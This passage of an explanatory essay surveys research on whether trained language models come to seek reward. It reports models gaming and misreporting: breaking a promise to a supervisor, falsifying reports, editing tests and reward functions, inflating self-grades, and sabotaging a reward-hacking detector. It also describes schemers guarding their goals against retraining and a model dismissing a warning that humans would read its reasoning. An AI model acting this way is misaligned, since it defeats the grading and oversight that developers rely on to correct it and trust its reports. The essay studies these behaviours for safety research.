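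Even under these assumptions, training doesn't have to produce reward-seeking, however long it runs, because either kind of attempt can eventually reach a perfect score. In the extreme case, a policy could memorize a table of good actions for every training task. Meinke thinks it is hopeless to test the model's assumptions one by one on existing training runs. He proposes starting with language models in which researchers can set how often reward-seeking occurs and how much it helps, then measuring what transfers.

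One commenter on the essay objected that the model ignores how much training it takes to acquire skills. If reasoning about the grader only works on top of the skill each task requires anyway, it might be more effective for training to improve that skill directly. But if the reasoning generalizes very well, it could reduce the need to learn each task separately, and training might come to favor it however rare it was at first. Adding this factor to the model could therefore strengthen either side of the argument.

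The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes well and isn't reward-seeking, which is a more serious problem for the argument from variety. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work are also useful on many tasks, and a robot can do both without considering its grader. In Meinke's model these abilities are part of local skill, and if they transfer well, the last row of the table may describe real training better than the rows above it. Variety then favors general competence, and reward-seeking gains an advantage only where knowing about the grader adds something that competence doesn't, such as when the tests contain an error.

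Another commenter thought Meinke had conflated planning ahead with treating the grading process as something to influence. He imagined a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise under threat of death, or offer helpful advice. Meinke replied that he was only distinguishing policies that reason about the grading process from policies that just take rewarded actions. A reward-seeker in his sense might give good advice, for instance because it works out what a good grader would reward, so his model can't show that a reward-seeking policy would tamper with anything.

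Højmark and colleagues doubt that adding more training tasks would remove reward-seeking once it exists, because a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model that does what its developers intend. They expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, partly because of what they found in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3.

### For its own sake or as a means

A policy might think about its grader for different reasons. Carlsmith says a model is *training-gaming* if it understands how its developers train it and deliberately tries to do well on some part of the process that assigns its reward. He compares it to an engineer who designs widgets with the performance review in mind.

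The engineer's motive is *terminal* if they like good reviews for their own sake, and *instrumental* if they want a raise to buy a nicer house. A model could have an odd instrumental motive, such as wanting its designers to get raises. Carlsmith worries most about models motivated by power, which he calls *schemers*. A schemer seeks reward now so that it or other AIs will have more power later.

The office robot might, for example, care about watering plants while the person rewards it for binning trash. If it waters the plants during training, the updates will make it care about trash instead. So it bins trash until training stops, and then waters the plants. Carlsmith calls this guarding a goal. He doubts that it would work reliably, because the updates may keep changing the robot's goals even while it earns high reward. In 2023 he roughly estimated a 25% chance that using ordinary methods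 to train a goal-directed and somewhat better-than-human model that understands its situation would produce one that performs well in substantial part to gain power.

Meinke's *p* includes both kinds of motive, since either can lead to the same reasoning about the grader. One argument for expecting schemers is that many long-term goals would each give a model a reason to earn reward now. An argument against is that a schemer needs extra reasoning to work out why reward serves its real goal. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that this extra reasoning might gradually disappear if it never changes what the model does in training. A robot that began by binning trash for the sake of the plants could then end up wanting only the reward.

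### A trained reward-seeker beside AIXI

AIXI seeks reward from its first step because Hutter's formula adds up reward, and nothing AIXI learns can give it another goal. A trained policy acquires this goal, if at all, through the combined effects of pretraining, tasks and updates, and further training can weaken it. In Mallen and Shlegeris's account, a reward-seeking motive favors actions expected to bring reward, but other motives may outweigh it. A trained policy might also change its goals by reflecting on them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the account leaves out reflection.

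The two also differ in what they pursue. AIXI adds up the number *r* in its percepts. A trained policy may never receive that number, so it has to form its own idea of what counts as reward. Carlsmith lists several candidates. The tidying robot might want the camera to show a clean floor, the person to approve, or a high number to appear in the log. In training these nearly always occur together, so we can't tell from the rewards which one it wants. If it finds a way to edit the log without affecting its training, it can get the high number without the other two.

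A robot trained by reward might want something that no physical process delivers, such as the approval that the graders of 2023 would have given. It would then have less reason to interfere with today's graders, though Carlsmith thinks training would tend to correct a policy that ignored changes in how its developers grade it.

Redwood Research places reward-seekers in a wider family of *fitness-seekers*, which pursue some form of success in training or deployment. Some might care more about being deployed than about reward. Suppose developers truthfully offer a robot the maximum reward for misbehaving in a sealed test. A robot that cares only about reward in that test would accept, even though its developers might then refuse to deploy it. A robot that wants to be deployed would decline, to hide its motives. AIXI would compare the offered reward with the reward it expected to lose within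 its horizon by accepting.

AIXI's horizon moves forward with every step. The reward-seekers Carlsmith describes look only to the end of the *episode*, the period over which training rewards or penalizes the consequences of their actions. If the person scores each afternoon's tidying separately and nothing carries over, the robot's horizon shrinks as evening approaches, whereas AIXI's would extend into the next day. Carlsmith thinks people sometimes conclude too quickly that a model that seeks reward on the episode also seeks reward for all time.

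Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match one conversation. If a model gets one score for writing a program and another for its confession about whether it cheated, the confession is a separate episode. A policy could also care about only the rewards that reinforce its current action, rather than all the rewards in the episode. When a single reward arrives at the end, as is standard for language models, such a policy behaves the same as one that cares about the whole episode.

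But a model might also care about rewards beyond its own episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* points out that pretraining text often refers to an AI system by one name, so a model may regard every copy of itself as "me" and want reward for all of them. Training on confessions makes this less likely, because a copy that covers up for another lowers its own score. For a model that wants reward for its own sake, the essay tentatively estimates a 55% chance that it cares only about reward in its own episode, a 25% chance that it cares about reward beyond the episode and hides this to protect the goal, and a 20% chance that it cares about reward beyond the episode but doesn't protect the goal in this way.

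Developers also train models to split a job among copies of themselves, and Meinke has argued that this rewards a model for treating the copies' success as its own. He mentions a model that had learned to hack its rewards and then sabotaged research on detecting such hacks, apparently so that later copies could get reward more easily. This is weak evidence about ordinary training, because researchers had built the model to study reward hacking. AIXI's formula refers to a single stream of percepts, so there is no similar uncertainty about whose reward it counts.

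AIXI applies the same rule to every history, but a trained policy may seek reward in some situations and not in others. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from Anthropic that cared about hacking its rewards in programming tasks but behaved as intended in conversation. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, the misbehavior of current systems increasingly resembles fitness-seeking but is still somewhat incoherent.

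The difference is clearer in deployment, because AIXI's percepts always include a reward, while a deployed policy may have no grader. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a policy that sought only reward on the current episode would do then. It might act as though it were still in training, in case its actions were being graded. A robot that reasoned this way would keep putting cups in the bin in an empty office as long as it assigned some chance to receiving a reward.

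## Do trained models act on beliefs about what is rewarded?

In a 2022 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, a game agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. The coin always lay at the right end of the level, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, so the scores couldn't show whether the agent had learned to collect the coin or to run to the right. To find out, someone has to move the coin and see whether the agent follows it.

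The result fits Turner's account well, since reward shaped the network but left it with a habit that had nothing to do with reward. But the agent knew only its game and could not form beliefs about the source of its rewards. A language model already has many such beliefs when reward training starts. Researchers can test whether it acts on them by creating cases where the grader rewards something other than what people want, and seeing which the model follows.

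### Why watching the model isn't enough

A reward-seeker behaves well whenever its grader rewards good behavior, so good behavior is weak evidence about a model's motives. Cheating is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks by 32% to 170%. A model that exploits such flaws may be thinking about its grader, or it may have learned a trick, such as marking every difficult test to be skipped, just as the game agent learned to run to the right.

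Some reasoning models also write about graders in their chain of thought, the text they produce before answering. Højmark and colleagues found that, on tests designed to elicit this, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 wrote about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So a model may act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. It may also write at length about graders and then act in a way that doesn't clearly follow from what it wrote.

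Another way to test this is to tell the model what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues added a note to simple programming questions saying that the grader preferred one style of code, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. Both o3 checkpoints moved towards the grader's style. When the note came in the user's message, gpt-5.5, a later OpenAI model, favored the grader over the two other parties by 19 and 40 percentage points. After the researchers added a single line hinting at a hidden task, it instead favored the other parties by 9 and 5 points. In some transcripts the model considers whether the note is a trap, so this kind of test partly measures what the model thinks the tester wants to see.

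### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, therefore changed the model's beliefs beforehand and left the test questions unchanged.

The robot's owners could do something similar by making two copies of it and giving each a stack of old memos and training manuals to read. In the first stack, the person with the button rewards going round the bins clockwise, while the office manager wants the robot to go counterclockwise. In the second stack, these preferences are reversed. The owners then ask both copies to empty the bins, without mentioning a direction. If the first copy goes clockwise and the second counterclockwise, both are following the preferences of the person with the button rather than the manager's.

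The experiment uses coding style instead of direction. A Python programmer can build a list in one expression, called a list comprehension, or item by item in a loop. The researchers also used the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program stop. They chose these styles because neither option is the correct one, so the model can follow its habits or somebody's preference. The documents cover the preferences of the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, as well as a fictional European Union law. The researchers expected the law to matter least and used it as a control.

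To plant a belief, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A language model broke the description into separate facts and expanded these into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, internal memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under test to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents describe what each party rewards or prefers. They never show an AI adopting the style, because the model might then simply copy it.

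Early attempts planted one belief at a time and failed. In one, researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that only wanted to help its users could similarly infer that they would want what a grader prefers. In the final version, each copy therefore learns that the two parties have opposed preferences, so it can't satisfy one by satisfying the other.

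For a style *f*, such as comprehensions, let *R*₁ be the share of programs that use *f* when the model believes that the grader prefers *f* and the rival party prefers its opposite. Let *R*₂ be the share when the beliefs are reversed. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂))

A positive gap means the grader influences the model's choices more than the rival does. Log-odds are useful because they give more weight to changes near 0 or 100%, where a share has little room to move. A change from 50% to 60% counts as 0.4, while one from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5. A small correction prevents shares of exactly 0 or 100% from giving infinite values. The gap measures only relative influence, so it would be zero both for a model that neither party influenced and for one that both influenced equally.

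### Models with known loyalties

The researchers first tried the method on models whose loyalties they had chosen. They started with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and put it in a simulated workspace where graders, users and OpenAI's leadership wanted incompatible things. They told the model whom to please and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had its reasoning rewritten to present the loyalty as its own, and trained the model on the edited attempts. This produced one model that pleased graders, one that pleased users and one that pleased the leadership.

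On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three models. When it set the grader against users, for example, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 points between the two copies. On three other sets of tasks, the method also identified the right party for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users.

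Højmark and colleagues attribute this failure to the model. The original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favour the grader, so training it to please users had to work against that tendency and seems to have been less effective. When asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, whereas the grader-pleasing model named the grader 99% of the time. Compared with the original model, the user-pleasing model's gap had moved towards users on all four sets of tasks. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the method measured the model's preference incorrectly or correctly detected a preference that hadn't fully changed. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is therefore better evidence than a small gap in a single model.

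The validation has other weaknesses. The three models learned their loyalties from a fairly small set of examples, so these may be shallower than loyalties that develop over a long reinforcement learning run. Planting the beliefs also weakened the loyalties. In held-out workspace tasks, the models acted for their chosen party in 67–72% of cases before reading the documents and in 37–46% afterwards, though they still favored that party about three times as often as either of the others.

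### The grader's growing pull on o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that was part of o3's training. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to disable a monitor, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

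On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to preferences in general.

The researchers put the probability that the overall gap had grown at practically 100% for each of the grader's three rivals. On a set of ethical dilemmas, however, the probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%, so it had more likely shrunk. These probabilities account for random variation in the model's answers but not for differences between training runs, and all the evidence about growth comes from one run.

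Nobody cares much about quotation marks, so the researchers repeated the experiment using honesty instead. The new documents describe a task blocked by an obstacle. In one version, the grader rewards getting round the obstacle secretly, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the obstacle secretly bypassed. The model is then given a programming task that it can finish only by using a certain file-editing tool. To get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

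| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before anyone had planted a belief, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. It seems to have been acting from the start as if the grader rewarded only finished tasks. It mostly stopped breaking its promise when documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. This kind of honesty may last only as long as the model believes that someone is grading it.

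In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentions that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. Its reasoning then states that the grader runs tests, that the tests will fail if it keeps the promise, and that it wants to complete the task. It makes the promise and uses the tool anyway.

These results are hard to explain by habit alone. Both copies of each checkpoint were given texts about the same subjects, and the texts differed mainly in who wanted what. A robot with only a trash habit wouldn't change its route after reading about the preferences of the person with the button. The results count against the view that trained networks don't care about reward at all, at least for models like these.

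But they don't meet the conditions under which Turner said he would be wrong, because he requires a model to try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that breaks its promise to a supervisor doesn't change the tests. The late checkpoint also fell short of an ideal reward maximizer, which would never have broken its promise if it was sure that the grader rewarded honesty. In the remaining 9% of cases, the model could have acted out of habit or failed to recall the documents.

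### Models that had learned to cheat

The method was also checked on two models that Højmark and colleagues had no part in training. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, on programming tasks where the reward depended on passing tests, and both had learned to edit the test files.

They compared these models with the originals on the choice between comprehensions and loops. The shift in the grader's favor, averaged over its three rivals, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The planted documents don't mention editing tests, and editing tests has no obvious connection with how a program builds a list, so training on cheating had apparently taught the models something broader about satisfying graders.

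The measurement agrees with Redwood Research's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the cheating more deeply than Kimi K2.5. The two models' absolute figures are harder to compare, because Kimi K2.5 comes from another company and has little reason to treat OpenAI's leadership as an authority.

Planting the beliefs may have altered the cheating too. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited test files in only 2% of attempts, no more than the original model with the same documents. It still passed a deliberately impossible test more often than the original did (39% of attempts against 16%), usually by writing a special case into its program.

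The original gpt-oss-120b was a finished release, and it still favored the grader's style over those of the other parties, with a gap of 33 points. Leaning towards the grader is therefore not confined to unfinished checkpoints, though the user-pleasing model's result is a reason not to read much into a single model's gap.

### Could something else explain the trend?

One rival explanation is that later checkpoints of o3 remembered the planted documents better. All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when the researchers asked directly who preferred what, but the later ones mentioned the planted preferences more often while writing code. In the longest chains of thought on the ten ethical-conflict tasks, the rate of these mentions rose from about 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one.

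The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each rival. But this filter left very little data. It kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten tasks, and none on several of them.

Greater recall may not be a rival explanation to reward-seeking. When the models mentioned a planted preference, it was nearly always the grader's, and a model that thinks about its grader more often while it works could reasonably count as more reward-seeking. It could also just be a better programmer that associates code with tests, and tests with graders. Højmark and colleagues propose separating these possibilities by setting the grader's preferences against those of a source just as closely tied to programming, such as Python's official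 style guide, but they haven't yet run that experiment. They point out that the trend also appears in the tasks built around ethical conflicts, which makes a pure programming effect less likely.

It is also unclear whether the models found the documents believable. A grader might well check coding style, but a company's leadership is unlikely to have a policy on quotation marks, and a more sophisticated model might be less likely to believe it does. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate the documents' realism from 1 to 20. The late checkpoint's ratings were 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, but the drop was similar for all the parties. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, since a model's rating may not reflect how much it absorbed.

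This doubt applies less to the late checkpoint's 87% in the honesty experiment. Those documents said that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, which is easy to believe, and the model still usually broke its promise. The doubt applies more to the 9%, because the model may not have believed that the leadership wanted tasks finished at any cost. In that case, honesty was the safer way to please everyone.

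The most awkward evidence comes from the simpler tests, in which the prompt states the grader's preference. The grader's influence on o3 didn't grow consistently between the early and late checkpoints, and in many comparisons it shrank. Five further tests that also put the information in the prompt or the workspace showed no consistent ordering of the checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint's reasoning about being tested distorted the results. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would reduce its response to any note.

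Both explanations are plausible. But the researchers trust the document method partly because it gives the order they expected, and they acknowledge that these other signals do little to distinguish their explanation from the possibility that reward-seeking didn't grow. They also revised the documents and the training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably, so if it found nothing in a new model, that could mean either that the model was indifferent to its grader or that the recipe didn't suit it.

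### Thinking about the grader, before and after safety training

OpenAI had already found, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), that o3 reasoned more and more about graders during the same run. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

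Metagaming is broader than suspecting an alignment test. Over the training run, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. It also rose in tasks where the chains of thought stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't just writing more about everything. OpenAI still observed a very low rate of successful reward hacking in training over this period, which suggests that a model can think more about its grader without finding many ways to cheat it.

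Metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking, because a model could work out what its grader rewards and then ignore it. In one test, the model reasoned about a widening range of things the grader might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to its starting level.

How much metagaming fell after the capability run depended on the test. One test sets an impossible programming task and checks whether the model falsely claims to have finished it. On this test, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of answers at the end of the run to 58.3% in the released o3. On the test with the falsified report, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the released model had become honest for good reasons on that second test or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

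In a third test, the model was told that a high score would keep it from being deployed. Between the end of the run and release, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, or at least rarely visible. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding assistant, Codex, and in about 0.03% of model turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

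*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler test on the same line of models. The prompt asks for an odd or an even number, but data elsewhere in the prompt indicates that the other kind will earn a reward. The late checkpoint consistently followed the hint instead of the instruction more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did.

The late checkpoint seemed to respond to the hint's meaning. It followed the hint when the label was "reward", "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". It also decoded a hint written in a programming language known for being almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt had made clear that this would be misaligned and unwanted, or had warned that a human would read its reasoning. In some of the cases with that warning, its reasoning concluded that the warning was a bluff.

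The lower rate in the released o3 suggests that safety training can weaken a model's tendency to follow a reward hint. In the comments, the post's author argues that this tendency was "definitely not completely undone", because the released model still cheats in use and sometimes behaves well because it recognizes a test. Another commenter thinks the safety training mostly worked for the right reasons. The test is too simple to settle the disagreement, since a model that no longer wants the reward and a model that suspects a trap will follow the hint at the same rate.

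### Signs inside the network

Researchers can also look for thoughts about graders that don't appear in a model's output. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a simple detector, called a probe, to find a particular idea in them.

Anthropic has published similar results in the system cards that accompany its new models. In May 2026 it reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Højmark and colleagues note that these signs appeared even when neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

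In June, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represented training tasks with an exploitable grader differently from tasks without one. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. A network can represent an idea without the idea affecting what it does, so the researchers also pushed the model's activations away from the direction that represented the grader. The model's behavior changed and its reward fell, so at least some of what it did in training depended on that representation.

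Anthropic reports that suppressing grader awareness mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and caused no egregious increase in misaligned behavior. Grader awareness was also weaker in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks. When the researchers made training tasks look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed significantly although grader awareness fell only a little, so other factors must also have affected those habits. Most of the time, grader awareness appeared to be only a passive belief that someone would grade the work.

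Højmark and colleagues treat these findings as consistent with their own results but not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. Planting documents changes what a model believes and shows whether it acts on the belief, whereas the Anthropic experiment weakens the model's representation of the grader and shows what depends on it. The two methods are useful together because they have different weaknesses. The documents might change the model in unintended ways, and the direction that Anthropic suppressed might carry information besides thoughts about a grader.

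### Whether reward is the end or the means

None of these experiments can show whether a model pursues its grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues leave this distinction out of their definition because both kinds of model act on the same beliefs while someone is watching.

In the discussion of the toy environment, one participant thought that the late checkpoint must be close to wanting only the reward for its current episode. He argued that a schemer would see that following such an obvious hint would expose its motives and might lead its developers to retrain it. On this view, the odd-or-even test works as a test of honesty, and the checkpoint revealed its motives by following the hint.

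The post's author replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint. It had received only capability training up to that point, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. It might have judged correctly that developers wouldn't pay for expensive retraining over a toy test. A model that first pursued reward for some hidden purpose could also come to do so by habit, without thinking of the purpose each time. The author doubted that this model had a coherent long-term plan, because it wasn't capable enough at long tasks.

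The usual way to separate the two motives is to offer the model a reward that only one kind of reward-seeker would accept. With this checkpoint, almost any mention of reward led the model to reason at length about the test's real purpose, including what the designers wanted the model to think they wanted. The author concluded that such reasoning could support nearly any interpretation.

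## What trained systems do when they can affect their own score

A model that writes code in whatever style it thinks its grader prefers still leaves the grading to the grader, whereas AIXI with a delusion box would take over the grading. Researchers have observed trained systems in several situations where the systems could influence their own scores, and the systems often did. A system may do this for several reasons, so we should ask in each case whether it altered the process that computes its reward, whether training had rewarded similar acts, whether it gave up the task for the score, and whether it tried to secure reward for later. The three views predict different answers to these questions.

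| | AIXI | Reinforced habit | Learned reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the reward process? | Whenever it expects more reward in total | Only if training has strengthened such acts | If it expects a better score |
| Needs earlier reward for similar acts? | No | Yes | Not for the act itself, but usually for thinking about the grader |
| Gives up the task for the score? | Yes, if that pays more | Only where that has paid before | Yes, where the two conflict |
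| Secures later reward? | Yes, within its horizon | No | Only the rewards it cares about, which may end with the episode |

### Apples and blocks

In most simulated environments, the agent can't tamper with how it receives its reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes an environment built at DeepMind in which it can. The agent collects apples in a simulated 3D world, where two blocks store its reward as the difference between their positions along one axis. A program standing in for the supervisor records each reward by moving one of the blocks. The agent can push the blocks like any other object, and it learns from whatever reward their positions then indicate. The researchers judge the agent by a separate score, taken directly from the simulation, that it can't tamper with.

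The supervisor's program places its block relative to where the base block originally stood. If the agent pushes the supervisor's block, the error is corrected at the next recorded reward, but pushing the base block makes every later reading wrong as well. A single push of the base block can therefore raise the agent's reward permanently, which looks like an attempt to secure future reward even if the agent moved the block by accident.

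In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained neural networks in this environment, and standard algorithms produced agents that tampered with the reward process. The researchers knew of no earlier experiments on tampering incentives in deep reinforcement learning. Training had rewarded these agents for tampering. An agent that happens to move a block and gets a higher reward will move blocks more often, just as the robot that pressed its button once in a hundred episodes came to press it most of the time.

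The remedy that Uesato and colleagues tested shows how much depends on which acts training rewards. Their supervisor gives approval, a number for how good an action is once its long-term consequences are counted, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions from its policy independently. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. The update uses only the answer:

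change in θ = α · *d* · ∇log π(*k* | *s*)

Here *k* is the action the agent asked about, and *d* is the approval the agent receives, after any tampering. In ordinary training, *k* would be the action the agent had just taken.

Suppose the tidying robot bins trash with probability 0.8 and presses its button with probability 0.2. The supervisor's approval is 1 for binning and 0 for pressing, but each press adds 10 to the feedback at that step. In ordinary training, the robot receives 1 for binning and 10 for pressing, an average of 2.8. The push on the logit for pressing is 0.2 × (10 − 2.8) = 1.44, so the robot learns to press.

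With decoupling, the extra 10 arrives in a fifth of steps, regardless of which action the robot asked about. The robot then receives an average of 1 + 2 = 3 when it asks about binning and 0 + 2 = 2 when it asks about pressing. The overall average is still 2.8, but the push on pressing is now 0.2 × (2 − 2.8) = −0.16, the same as if the robot couldn't tamper.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the same cancellation happens on average whenever tampering adds an amount that doesn't depend on the question. The supervisor doesn't have to recognize tampering when asked about it. In their experiments, the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The proof doesn't cover a robot that persuades its supervisor to like button presses, because persuasion would raise the feedback for one question and not the other. The theory also assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well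 enough to judge actions accurately.

The decoupled agents could still have raised the number they received by pushing the blocks. A planner that ranked its actions by that number, as AIXI does, would have kept pushing. The trained agents didn't, because the updates no longer reinforced pushing. This result therefore fits reinforced habit much better than it fits AIXI. It comes from agents that learned from scratch by policy gradient or Q-learning, without a language model's knowledge of reward.

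### Models that mark their own work

Developers increasingly ask language models to assess their own output. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests what happens when their assessment is used as the reward. The experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure compared the summaries with reference texts.

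Each model trained for 500 rounds with REINFORCE under one of three arrangements. In the first, the reward was the true score. In the second, the model also gave itself a grade between 0 and 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third arrangements used the same prompts, so any difference between their results must come from using the grade as the reward.

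On summaries, Llama's reward in the third arrangement rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05. When the true score was the reward, it settled at about 0.20. Grade inflation, meaning the average grade minus the average true score, reached about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. Some of this was ordinary overconfidence, since models whose grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right answers are clear, those models showed almost no inflation or underrated themselves.

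The study also proves that the best policy always gives itself the top grade. If honest work earns at most *r* per step and a false grade earns 1, then replacing one honest step with a false grade gains at least 1 − *r*, whatever comes later. AIXI would reason this way, but the trained models could have learned to do so without such reasoning. REINFORCE makes a model more likely to repeat grades that were followed by high reward, and here a high grade is the reward. On summaries, the models already gave themselves high grades, so training had many to reinforce.

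That may also explain why inflation was worst on summaries. The paper suggests instead that an ambiguous task makes a guaranteed reward look more attractive than an honest attempt. Starting with models that are equally overconfident on every task could separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't do this.

The paper calls the behavior wireheading, but the reward process worked as the researchers had built it. They had given the models the button and trained them to press it. Llama mostly stopped doing the task, but Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so taking the easy reward didn't always stop a model from doing the task. Neither model could secure later reward, because the same grade was available in every round. The result shows that this arrangement is a bad way to train a model, but we would expect the same result from habit, AIXI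 or a learned reward-seeker.

### From small cheats to larger ones

A better test lets the system tamper in a way that training has never rewarded. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes such a test. The early stages of training rewarded mild dishonesty, such as flattering a user's political views, and a later stage rewarded falsifying a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the models access to a mock-up of their own training code, including the function that calculated their reward, and some models rewrote that function.

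The model rewrote that function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful, without the dishonest stages, never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the model to stop flattering users made the later tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The comparison with the helpful model is evidence against any view that models tamper regardless of their training history. AIXI would have edited the function in nearly every trial once it understood what the function did. Habit could explain the rare cases of tampering, if falsifying a checklist had strengthened a general tendency to edit whatever file records success. A model that had learned to think about its score could also produce them, and 45 cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. In seven of those cases the model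 changed the tests, which may have been an attempt to protect the new reward. But programmers routinely update a function's tests when they change the function, and a model trained on their code might do the same without any such plan.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, used a setup closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training that they knew could be cheated this way. The model learned to make the tests report success on programs that didn't work. As it learned this, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to help write a detector for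 reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

Here the model interfered with how its work was scored and gave up the task, both of which training had rewarded. Sabotaging the detector comes closest to securing future reward, because a weak detector would let later models cheat undetected. But helping a malicious user brings no reward now or later, so reward-seeking can't explain everything the model learned.

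In the study's most informative experiment, the researchers changed one line to tell the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases and earned the same rewards, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Permission would matter to AIXI only if it changed the reward that followed, which it didn't here. The result makes sense if an update strengthens both the act and the thoughts that led to it. Cheating against instructions would then strengthen the model's willingness to do what it knows is wrong, and permission would replace that with something closer to following the prompt. This supports Turner's picture of reward as something that shapes a network, but leaves open whether that shaping produces a desire for reward.

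### Cheating when the score trains nothing

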